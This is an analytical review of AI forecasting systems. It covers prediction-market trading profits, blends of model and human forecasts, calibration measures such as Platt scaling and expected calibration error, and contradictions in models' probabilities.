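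A record of frequent wins may also hide the risk a trader is taking. Someone who pays 95 cents for contracts worth 93 cents loses 2 cents per contract on average, yet has a 48% chance of winning the first ten bets in a row. Such a trader may look skilled for months before the first loss. This strategy alone could produce a gain of 6% over three months, but it couldn't multiply a trader's money by 55,000, because a winning 95-cent contract returns only about 5%.

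Bets on long shots, by contrast, usually lose but pay many times the stake when they win. The University of Chicago, whose researchers helped to build Prophet Arena, gives an example in which o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, put Toronto FC's chance of winning at 30% when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid about nine times the stake. If 11% was the right probability, the same bet would lose about eight times out of nine and roughly break even over time, so one win is very little evidence of which forecast was better.

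Even profits that come from skill may not reflect better judgement. A bot that reads an announcement and trades within seconds makes money because the price hasn't moved yet, not because it weighs the evidence better than other traders. Astral Codex Ten points out that a good human trader may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to analyse it, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price moves. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

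Many of those markets must be thin, with few traders and little money in them. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents, its true chance of paying out is 30%, and only $500 worth is for sale at that price. Buying all of it makes $250 on average, and then the opportunity is gone. Making $1.94 million would take almost 8,000 such trades. Hundreds of trades a week for seven months could add up to that many, but only a handful of people would have set the prices. Beating those prices would be weak evidence of how the AI would do against a busy market, such as one on a central bank's next decision.

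The trader's comments support this explanation. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't multiply his money by the same factor again because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar programs were starting to compete for what was left. His co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says in La Gazette France's *L'IA qui prédit l'avenir, de quoi attirer la finance, les entreprises* that Preseen sells forecasts instead of running an investment fund because selling forecasts could bring in far more.

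A trader can also profit from an AI that is less accurate than the market overall, so trading profits and poor benchmark results can both be genuine. For example, an AI might be less accurate than the market price on 900 questions and more accurate on another 100. If its user can tell which 100 those are, perhaps because they involve obscure statistics that few people follow, the user can bet only on them. On ForecastBench, the same AI would probably be one of the 442 that did worse than the price. Trading profits also depend on both the AI and the person who decides which markets to enter and how much to stake.

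As more traders use AI, prices will become harder to beat. Econlib, an economics website, argues that prices will come to reflect AI traders' insights, so no single AI will be smarter than a market containing many AIs and people. The first claim seems right, but the second is too strong, because the best system may have too little money to move the price all the way to its own forecast, and it can profit only if some errors remain. The Straits Times quotes Veselovsky as expecting AI systems to dominate these markets soon.

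AI trading would also make market prices harder to use as a benchmark for human forecasting. An AI that trails the price may be missing something that people know, or something that another AI has already traded on. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need forecasts that people made without AI.

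## Does adding human forecasts still improve the models' forecasts?

In most published tests, blending an AI's forecasts with those of a crowd or a market gives more accurate forecasts than the AI alone, which means the AI was not efficient relative to those people. The exceptions mostly involve weak human forecasters or very few questions, and in one the AI had probably already seen the market price. Nobody seems to have published a blend of the Pros' forecasts with those of the best current bots.

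### An early system and the crowd

The system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* searched for news articles, summarised them and averaged several forecasts from language models. On 914 test questions from five platforms, the system scored 0.179 and the human crowd scored 0.149. An average of the two that gave the crowd four times as much weight as the system scored 0.146.

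Adding the system's forecasts improved the crowd's score by 0.003, while adding the crowd's forecasts improved the system's score by 0.033. Only the second gain is evidence against the system's efficiency.

The best weight to give the human forecast in a blend depends on the two Brier scores and on D, the mean squared distance between the forecasts:

$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{B_{\text{AI}} - B_{\text{human}}}{2D}$$

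This weight falls to zero only when the AI's lead equals D, as it would for an efficient AI. The published scores imply that D was about 0.056, so the system and the crowd typically differed by about 24 percentage points. That makes the best weight on the crowd about 77%, close to the 80% the researchers used.

Adding the crowd's forecasts still improved the score slightly on the questions that suited the system best. When the crowd was unsure, the question was fairly new and the system had found at least five relevant articles, the system scored 0.240, the crowd 0.247 and a blend of the two 0.237. The blend's 0.003 improvement over the system alone is no larger than the standard error of either score, so this is only weak evidence that a crowd can improve the forecasts of an AI that outscores it.

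### The AIA Forecaster

The best-documented blend of AI forecasts with market prices is in the November 2025 report on the AIA Forecaster, a system developed at the hedge fund Bridgewater's AIA Labs.

Ten AI agents research each question separately. Each agent chooses its own searches and can follow up on what it finds, whereas earlier systems mostly ran a fixed set of queries. A supervisor agent then reads the ten lines of reasoning, looks for disagreements (about how often similar events happen, for example) and runs more searches to settle them. If the supervisor is highly confident in its revised forecast, the system uses that forecast; otherwise, it uses the average of the ten. Finally, the system multiplies the log-odds by √3, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%, because language models tend to make forecasts too close to 50%.

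In a backtest on 498 ForecastBench questions from 2024, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecaster median scored 0.1110, a difference that Alur and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. They also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, which nobody had done for the crowd in the 539 comparison. The system still scored better, even with the multiplier most favorable to the superforecasters.

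Leakage is still a concern, since Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the forecast date. They had a language model flag suspicious results, then replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags. This raised the score of a simpler version of the system only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. They call this the worst case, but the flagging model missed 9 of the 25 leaks found in a manual check of 502 search records.

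A live test in August 2025 avoided the problem. The system forecast open prediction markets without seeing their prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111, but 64 markets are too few to show which was better.

The live test also gives a rough idea of whether market prices could still improve the system's forecasts. On 1,750 markets that were still open, the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the prices was 0.052. If the difference was the same on the 64 closed markets, a system that prices couldn't improve would have led them by about 0.052, but the actual lead was 0.011. Under the same assumption, a simple average of the forecasts and prices would have scored about 0.093, better than either alone. But prices may behave differently in markets that are about to close, and with 64 outcomes the true lead could be much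 larger or smaller.

Alur and colleagues fitted blends of human and model forecasts on two sets of past questions. One was a new set of 322 questions about politics, economics and technology from busy markets, with forecasts at five dates for each. The other was 76 market questions from ForecastBench. For each set, they chose weights between 0 and 1 that added up to 1, and scored the blend on forecasts left out of the fitting.

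| | Busy markets | ForecastBench market questions |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster alone | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Market price alone | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Blend | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Weight on the AIA Forecaster | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| Weight on the market price | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) |

On the busy markets, the market price alone scored better than the AIA Forecaster and received two-thirds of the weight in the combined forecast. Adding the price improved the AI's score by 0.020, and the interval for the price's weight is far from zero. This is strong evidence that the AIA Forecaster was not efficient relative to those traders. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow because the five forecasts on each question share one outcome, but that is unlikely to explain a weight of 0.67.

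On the ForecastBench questions, adding the market price made the AI's forecasts slightly worse, and Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing. With only 76 questions, though, the data are compatible with a weight on the price of up to 0.58. The AI had probably also used the price already. Elsewhere in the report, the system scores 0.085 on this set without the price and 0.075 with it, and the forecasts used in the blend are the ones that scored 0.075. If the AI had used the price, it had already improved the forecasts by 0.010 before anyone fitted the weights.

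The superforecasters scored 0.074 on the same 76 questions, almost the same as the AI. Blending their forecasts with the AI's would have tested efficiency relative to superforecasters more directly, but the report blends the AI's forecasts only with market prices.

### Larger and more recent tests

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, ran a much larger test on 4,974 resolved questions. Four freely available models from OpenAI and Meta gave forecasts without searching the web or seeing anyone else's forecast. The researchers then blended these with an existing forecast for each question, usually a market price or a crowd forecast, but a statistical projection for 520 questions. They let the weights differ by source and estimated them only from questions that had resolved before each forecast.

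The best single model scored 0.0946, the best combination of the four models 0.0873, and the recalibrated existing forecasts 0.0757, where lower is better. The blend of the models and the existing forecasts scored 0.0732. Adding the models improved the existing forecasts' score by 3.35%, even though each model was much less accurate alone. But adding the existing forecasts to the combined models improved their score by 16%, so the models were far from efficient.

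The models mattered less when more people took part. Their combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the lowest participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the highest. They improved the play-money prices on Manifold by 0.0037, but the gain on Polymarket was a tenth of that and may have been zero. This fits the idea that prices in busy markets already reflect most of what a model could contribute, although busy markets may also differ from quiet ones in other ways.

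These results are weak evidence about the best bots of 2026, because the models in the study had no access to news. The study was also a backtest. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the models' contribution was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

The best blend of human and model forecasts sometimes gives the human forecasts no weight. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) blended a prediction market's flu forecasts with those of the FluSight ensemble, which combines many specialised flu models, and the best blend gave the market zero weight. However, FluSight isn't a language model, and the market's forecasts were weak, ranking at only the 14th percentile among the participating models on the Brier score.

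In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found something similar for language models. They asked models and people to rank 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money each would raise, while fundraising was still under way. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final order, compared with 0.45 for the best person, an investor with an MBA. Combining the two rankings gave a correlation of 0.67, worse than the model alone.

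An equal blend of two rankings can do worse than the better one alone, even if the weaker one contains useful information that the better one lacks. But if the researchers' method weighted the two equally, these correlations imply that the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.58, and that the best weight on the investor's ranking was only about 5%. Thirty projects are too few to rule out a much larger weight, and the study included only three investors.

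*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for yes-or-no decisions. A person and a machine each give an answer, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all six datasets, one of which used the public's forecasts from ForecastBench, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people but less accurate than the machine alone.

The rule overrides the machine only when both people reject its answer, so in those cases the machine must have been right more often than the people. Its forecasts could still be inefficient. Suppose a model gives an event a 90% chance, two people say it won't happen, and events with this combination of forecasts happen 65% of the time. "Yes" is still the better answer, but the model's forecast is 25 points too high, which we can tell from the two people's answers.

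### When the AI has already read the human forecast

Many systems use human forecasts deliberately. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, for example, describes one that receives the market price on ForecastBench's market questions. If the best combination of such a system's forecast and the market price gave the price zero weight, that wouldn't show how well the system would do without the traders. Anyone deciding whether to stop paying human forecasters should therefore test a version of the AI that hasn't seen their forecasts.

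Human forecasts are hard to remove completely. When Alur and colleagues withheld market prices, they also blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets, but a bot can still find human forecasts in news articles that quote betting odds or an analyst's prediction.

Models don't make full use of the human forecasts they see. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, showing two models the median human forecast made them 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied contracts on which words would come up in companies' earnings calls. Asking a model to treat the market price as a starting point improved its calibration, and then combining its forecast with the market price improved accuracy further.

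Showing a model the human forecast can also reduce how much the model's forecast adds when the two are blended. Tiwari and colleagues found that it cut the potential gain from blending by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The models probably moved towards the forecast they saw, so their answers reflected less of their own analysis.

### People with AI assistants

Studies of AI assistance test the reverse, whether models improve human forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from a language model. One group's assistant was designed to give good forecasting advice, and another's to be overconfident and neglect how often similar events happen. A control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions. Both assistants made people significantly more accurate than the control group, by 24% to 28%.

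Finding that people forecast better with an AI's help doesn't show that they can improve the AI's own forecasts. Suppose people score 0.20 alone, the AI scores 0.14 alone, and people who consult the AI score 0.15, where lower scores are better. Consulting the AI has improved people's scores by 25%, but they would have done better still to use its forecasts unchanged. To test the AI's efficiency, researchers would have to compare the assisted forecasts with the AI's own.

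The deliberately bad assistant also helped, so the gain may have come from spending longer on the question or having to argue a case, rather than from the AI's predictions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the study doesn't isolate the cause. The percentages depend heavily on one of the six questions. Without it, the good assistant's advantage over the control group was 41% and the bad one's was 29%.

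*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment that included forecasts from the models alone. It put 78 people into 26 teams, 14 of which could use one of four models. Among those 14 teams, the members' human capital predicted accuracy, but the model's benchmark scores did not. With only three or four teams per model, the experiment can't show reliably whether people improve on any particular model's forecasts.

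### The missing blend of Pros and bots

The most informative analysis would blend the Pros' forecasts with the bot team's. Metaculus already has the data, including 99 shared questions from spring 2026. The bots can't copy the Pros or the wider crowd. Metaculus collects both teams' forecasts before it reveals the crowd's, according to its *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*.

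One season would not be enough. When the weights on the two teams add up to 1, the standard error of the Pros' weight is roughly

$$\frac{1}{0.182 \times \sqrt{99}} \approx 0.55$$

where 0.182 is the spring spread in head-to-head scores, before multiplying by 100. With an error that large, the analysis could barely distinguish a weight of 0, meaning that the Pros added nothing, from a weight of 1, meaning that the bots added nothing. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 3,000 questions with the same level of disagreement. The second quarter of 2025 alone would give a standard error of about 0.25, because the teams disagreed more, but the result would describe bots that developers have since improved or replaced.

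Even if a Pro's forecast had a positive weight, the improvement in the blend might come from a different AI that the Pro had consulted. De Neufville writes in his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Metaculus could check whether AI use explains the improvement by asking some Pros to work without it.

De Neufville thinks the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. Metaculus could test this more directly by letting the Pros correct the bot team's forecasts after submitting their own.

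## Are the models' stated probabilities calibrated?

Models' stated probabilities are often miscalibrated. In several tests, adjusting a model's probabilities with a simple formula made them more accurate, so anyone who knew the model's record could have predicted the direction of its errors. But some systems give probabilities that are too extreme and others stay too close to 50%, so a correction that helps one system can hurt another.

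### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a forecaster is. Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot the average forecast in each bin against the share of those events that happened. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. If the forecaster is overconfident, events forecast at 90% happen less than 90% of the time, and events forecast at 10% happen more than 10% of the time. If the forecaster hedges, these errors are reversed.

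The expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency, with each bin weighted by its number of questions.

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to 40 of 100 events, and 28 of those happen (70%). The forecaster gives 20% to the other 60, and 12 of those happen (20%). The 90% forecasts are 20 percentage points too high and the 20% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08.

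In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

w is the share of questions with forecast p, o is how often those events happen, and ō is how often events happen overall. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. Unlike the ECE, it squares the gaps between p and o. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

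In the example, reliability is 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016, resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.016 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.196. Changing every 90% forecast to 70% would reduce the reliability term to zero and lower the score to 0.18.

A forecaster who answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but has no resolution and scores 0.24, much worse than the overconfident forecaster. Anyone who could tell the two groups of questions apart would know that 40% was too low for one group and too high for the other.

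Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster rarely has a measured ECE of zero, because events in a finite sample rarely happen exactly as often as their probabilities imply. With 300 questions spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would give such a forecaster an ECE of about 0.06.

### Recalibration as a test of efficiency

The most common correction is Platt scaling, which replaces a forecast p with a new forecast q:

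$$L(q) = a\,L(p) + b$$

L is the log-odds, as in the combination test. If a is above 1, the rule pushes forecasts away from 50%, and if a is below 1, it pulls them toward it. A positive b raises all forecasts and a negative b lowers them all. Researchers choose a and b using questions that have already resolved.

The rule contains no information about any particular event, so if it improves the forecasts on new questions, people could have predicted the direction of the original errors from the model's record. If the AI were efficient, applying the rule would make its forecasts worse on average, by the mean squared size of the changes. A successful rule therefore shows that the unadjusted model was inefficient relative to anyone who knew its record. People who had never seen its earlier forecasts might not have known which way to correct it.

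In its review of research on bots, Metaculus (2026) reports that Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores in the first two quarters of 2025 by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions (p < 0.001 for both). The yes-or-no gain is about as large as a year of progress by the best systems on ForecastBench. An adjustment based only on the forecast itself can't improve the Brier score by more than its reliability term, so that term must have been at least 0.016 on these questions. The bots' predictable errors therefore had a root-mean-square size of at least √0.016, or about 13 percentage points.

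Metaculus doesn't say whether it tested the rule on different questions from those it used to choose a and b. A rule tends to look better than it is on the outcomes used to fit it, but the effect is small when only two numbers are fitted. With about 200 yes-or-no questions, as in the second quarter, fitting a and b to an unbiased bot would typically appear to improve its Brier score by only about 0.0016. The larger doubt is whether the rule would have kept working the next season, after developers had switched to newer models. Metaculus also doesn't say whether the rule made forecasts more or less extreme. A gain averaged over many bots may not apply to the best ones.

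A correction for hedging chosen for one system can make another system's forecasts worse. Alur and colleagues use a multiplier of √3 to correct the AIA Forecaster's hedging. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same multiplier to averaged forecasts from a different system, which worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Language models therefore don't all hedge by that much, though this system's forecasts may still have been slightly too cautious. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster answered only 70% or 30%, the same multiplier would worsen the score by about 0.013, five times as much.

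Recalibration also worked in a test from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 results from related experiments and asked how likely a hypothesis was, such as that a drug makes a certain gene less active in a line of cancer cells. Fitting Platt scaling to the known answers made ordinary models almost as well calibrated as models specially trained to give calibrated probabilities. Much of the ordinary models' error therefore followed a simple pattern. The hypotheses were not about future events, so the result may not carry over to forecasts of elections or wars.

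Once a developer builds the rule into a system, the adjusted system needs its own test. The old bias is no longer evidence against it, as long as the correction keeps working. But Platt scaling with a positive coefficient *a* never changes the order of the forecasts, so it can't separate events that the model rated equally likely, even if people can. For example, market prices still improved the AIA Forecaster's forecasts on busy markets after recalibration.

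One rule for all questions can also hide biases that cancel out. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that its system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. The researchers therefore tried a version of Platt scaling with a separate adjustment for each source. That adjustment moves all of a source's forecasts up or down, so "overconfident" here may mean that the probabilities were too high, not too extreme. The researchers warn that they may have overestimated the benefit, because forecasts on the same question for other dates could remain in the data used to fit the rule.

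### Capping extreme forecasts

Some developers apply a cruder correction by capping their bots' forecasts, for example at 3% and 97%. After the autumn 2025 bot tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, capping correlated more strongly with score than any other feature did (r = 0.48, p = 0.005). Of the top 15, 47% capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the other winners.

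Metaculus suggests that capping protects a bot from rare blunders, such as misreading a question or relying on old news. This matters a lot under a logarithmic score. Suppose a bot gives 99.9% to events that happen only 97% of the time. Capping its forecasts at 97% would raise its head-to-head score by an average of about 7 points per question, but would improve its Brier score by less than 0.001. If the bot really were right 99.9% of the time, the cap would lower its head-to-head score by nearly 3 points per question.

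When Metaculus repeated the survey after the spring 2026 tournament, it found no correlation between capping forecasts and score among 41 bots (r = −0.03, p = 0.853). The samples differed somewhat, since the autumn figure covers only prize winners and the spring figure covers bots that answered at least 100 questions. But the autumn correlation was the strongest of many, so luck had probably inflated it. Neither survey compared the same bot with and without a cap, so developers who capped forecasts may have been more careful in other ways.

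Bots that pushed their forecasts away from 50% tended to do worse in spring (r = −0.30), but the correlation wasn't statistically significant, especially after Metaculus corrected for having tested 33 features.

### Overconfident or too cautious?

The most alarming figures on overconfidence come from KalshiBench, a set of 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models each question and its rules but no news or market price. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, between 0.284 and 0.298 for three other models, and 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster would get by answering every question with 40%, the share of events that happened.

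Most of these figures are probably wrong. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, yet its recorded probability of "yes" was at least 50% on 299 of the 300. It had apparently given its confidence in its answer, so the scoring treated a 95% confident "no" as a 95% forecast of "yes". When the recorded probability was above 90%, events happened only 34% of the time, but Nel also reports that the model's answers at that level of confidence were wrong only about 28% of the time. These two figures are consistent if most of those answers were "no".

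Comparing each model's average confidence in its answer with its share of correct answers avoids most of the problem:

| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

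The standard error of each difference is a little under 3 points, so Claude's difference could be due to chance, but the others almost certainly aren't. The models were overconfident, but by much less than the published ECEs suggest.

Claude's probabilities mostly agree with its yes-or-no answers, so its reliability diagram is worth examining. Its most confident forecasts were too extreme in both directions. Forecasts of 80% or more averaged about 91%, but only 69% of those events happened. Forecasts below 20% averaged 10%, and 19% of those events happened.

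Models were much better calibrated on Prophet Arena, where they received news articles and Kalshi's latest prices. Across 1,367 events, Yang and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.042 for GPT-5, 0.043 for Grok-4, 0.060 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.067 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five were lower than the market price's 0.069. Of the 23 models tested, the strong ones typically had an ECE of 0.05 or less and the weaker ones between 0.06 and 0.2.

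This doesn't mean the five models forecast better than the market. Claude Sonnet 4 was better calibrated than the price but had a worse Brier score, so the price must have better separated likely events from unlikely ones. About three-quarters of the events were in sports, and models may be less well calibrated on subjects where past frequencies are a poorer guide.

The two benchmarks used different models and questions, so we can't tell exactly why calibration was better on Prophet Arena. Access to news and prices is a likely reason. A model with no recent information should move its forecasts towards the base rate, and the models on KalshiBench didn't do this enough.

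In the biology test, by contrast, Igoe and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as underconfident, meaning that the hypotheses turned out to be true more often than the models had estimated. Both models ranked hypotheses fairly well. Given a random pair of one true and one false hypothesis, Claude gave the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But neither model had a significantly better Brier score than it would have had by answering 50% to everything.

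Part of this bias may come from the test's design. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half were true, whereas most drugs probably don't noticeably affect most genes, so a low starting estimate would be reasonable for a hypothesis picked at random. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse. The models also changed their probabilities in response to new experimental evidence by more than the outcomes justified.

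### Newer models, longer reasoning and training

In 2022 and 2023, researchers found that language models were well calibrated on exam questions after their initial training, but that the later training that turned them into chatbots made them less so. Nel plausibly suggests that people who rate a model's answers prefer confident ones, which would reward overconfidence. Nel also blames the initial training for not penalising miscalibration, but it does penalise it, because models in that stage learn to predict text under a logarithmic score.

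Newer models can still be poorly calibrated. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were far more capable than the models of 2023, but their probabilities in the biology test were badly off. On Prophet Arena, the stronger models tended to be better calibrated, but all of them had seen the market price.

Nel concludes that longer reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2, run at its highest reasoning setting, had the highest ECE. The scoring problem alone undermines that conclusion. Isolating the effect of reasoning would also require comparing the same model at different settings, whereas Nel compared GPT-5.2 with models from other companies.

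Metaculus made comparisons of that kind in the second quarter of 2025, but of accuracy, not calibration. More reasoning helped o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o3 did worse on its high setting. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62 points per question on the high setting and 6.47 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.94 with extended reasoning and 6.20 without. The intervals overlap a lot, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning helps. In the biology test, reasoning improved the open model Qwen3 before special training, but after the training, the version that reasoned did slightly worse than the one that answered immediately.

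That special training had a much larger effect than reasoning. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 on hypotheses whose answers they knew, with a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between the model's stated probability and the outcome. Like the Brier score, this reward favors probabilities that match how often the hypotheses are true. If the reward depended only on choosing the right side, 51% and 99% would earn the same. In all three areas of biology tested, the trained models did better than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The most accurate version, trained with a logarithmic score instead, had a Brier score of 0.177.

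Igoe and colleagues also trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on the third. Its calibration carried over to the new area, but much of its ability to rank hypotheses by how likely they were to be true did not. A specialist in that area could probably have improved its forecasts, even though they were calibrated.

Training on outcomes seems to help with real events too. Metaculus notes that Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B, which was trained on resolved questions, scored 0.179 (lower is better) on Metaculus questions held back from its training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without that training, scored 0.211. Better calibration and better resolution could both have contributed to the difference.

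### Human forecasters on the same questions

Nel writes that superforecasters have an ECE of about 0.03 to 0.05, but that figure doesn't come from the KalshiBench questions. Calibration is much easier on some questions than on others, so the figure can't show how superforecasters would have compared with these five models.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) suggests that poor calibration is the smaller part of the models' disadvantage relative to humans. The paper describes a program trained on past outcomes and human forecasts to correct models' forecasts. It improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, a larger gain than Metaculus reports for its bots, but the human baseline scored 0.061. The corrected model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't in about 74% of pairs, compared with about 96% for the human baseline. Only stretching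 or shrinking the model's probabilities couldn't close that gap, because it would leave their order unchanged.

FutureEval is the best place to compare the bots' calibration directly with the Pros', but Metaculus reported only accuracy for spring 2026. The pattern of wins suggests that the Pros gave more extreme probabilities than the bots, but it can't show whether the bots were hedging or the Pros were overconfident.

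One season is also too short to measure either team's calibration well. The spring comparison had 63 yes-or-no questions. With that many questions, a perfectly calibrated team that spread its forecasts evenly over five bins would have an ECE of about 0.09 by chance. That is higher than the ECE reported for any of the five models on Prophet Arena. Metaculus could get a better estimate for the Pros by pooling several seasons, but pooling the bots' seasons would mix current systems with ones their developers have since replaced.

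## Which errors in the models' forecasts can people still predict?

People can predict some of the models' errors without knowing anything about the subject, because the models' answers to related questions often contradict each other. They can also spot certain blunders as soon as they see the forecast. Models have probably underestimated progress in AI, but top human forecasters have made the same mistake. There is little evidence about which way the models err on conditional questions and forecasts years ahead.

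A model can be efficient even if it is often wrong about some type of question. Suppose it gives the plaintiff a 60% chance in each of 100 court cases, and 60 plaintiffs win. The other 40 lose, but someone who knows only that court cases are hard to predict can't improve any of the forecasts. If only 45 plaintiffs win, and about as few win the next year, anyone who knows the record can improve the model's next forecast by taking 15 points off. Overconfidence is predictable in the same way, because the correction is always towards 50%.

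### Conditional questions

In a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely B is if A happens, such as how likely a stock-market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. These questions are useful to people choosing between policies. Prediction markets seldom offer them, partly because the markets have to refund every bet if A doesn't happen. Several AI forecasting companies now offer them.

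Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested models on conditional questions. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the conditional ones. The article gives no figures. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They wouldn't guess how models compared with an average smart person, but hoped for better measurements within a few months.

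People could predict which way the models err if they knew how the models misunderstood a question, but a poor score alone doesn't show this. Suppose the chance of a recession is 20%, the chance of a crash is 10%, and the chance of a crash if there is a recession is 35%. Asked for the last of these, a model that ignores the condition will answer 10%, and one that gives the chance of both events will answer 0.20 × 0.35 = 7%. Both answers are far too low, and anyone who knew that a model tended to make either mistake could correct it. Without that knowledge, the finding shows only that models are weak on these questions.

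Researchers can score conditional forecasts more easily in a game, where they can change one thing and play on. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim* with Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilisations. They gave models a report on a game at turn 60. In some copies of the game, they then switched one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models in the comparison scored better, on average, when told about the change.

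Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 on questions with an added condition that changed nothing. When the condition was a real switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. The conditional wording therefore did not cause the worse score, but the altered games may have been harder to predict. Lee and colleagues describe this part of the benchmark as a demonstration.

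Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a policymaker what effect a decision would have. If the Democrats win because the economy is already doing badly, a crash may be more likely after a Democratic victory even if the victory does nothing to cause it. FutureSearch sells a separate tool for such questions, according to its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*. An AI can also forecast every combination of the relevant variables, which no human team would do, since ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations. Astral Codex Ten reports at least one company trying something similar, but no known study of how well it works. Outside a game, nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice, so it is hard to learn whether forecasts of a decision's effects are usually too high or too low.

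### Contradictory forecasts

A contradiction gives people a way to profit from a model's forecasts without knowing what will happen. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the chances that a share's return the next day would fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. One set of answers included these:

| Range | Model's probability |
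|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 40.00% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 38.33% |
| Between −1 and 1 | 81.67% |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 78.33%. Suppose each probability is the price in cents of a contract that pays a dollar if the return falls in that range. A trader buys the two narrow contracts for 78.33 cents and sells the wide one for 81.67 cents, which leaves 3.34 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the narrow contracts pays a dollar, which the trader uses to pay the buyer of the wide contract. If the return falls outside that range, nobody owes anything. The trader keeps the 3.34 cents either way, which makes this set of bets what philosophers and economists call a Dutch book.

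The two narrow probabilities should add up to the wide one, but here their sum is 3.34 points lower. The trader can't tell which of the three probabilities is wrong, but does know that the sum of the narrow ones is too low relative to the wide one. At least one of the forecasts must therefore fail the efficiency equation for anyone who sees all three, even someone who knows nothing about shares.

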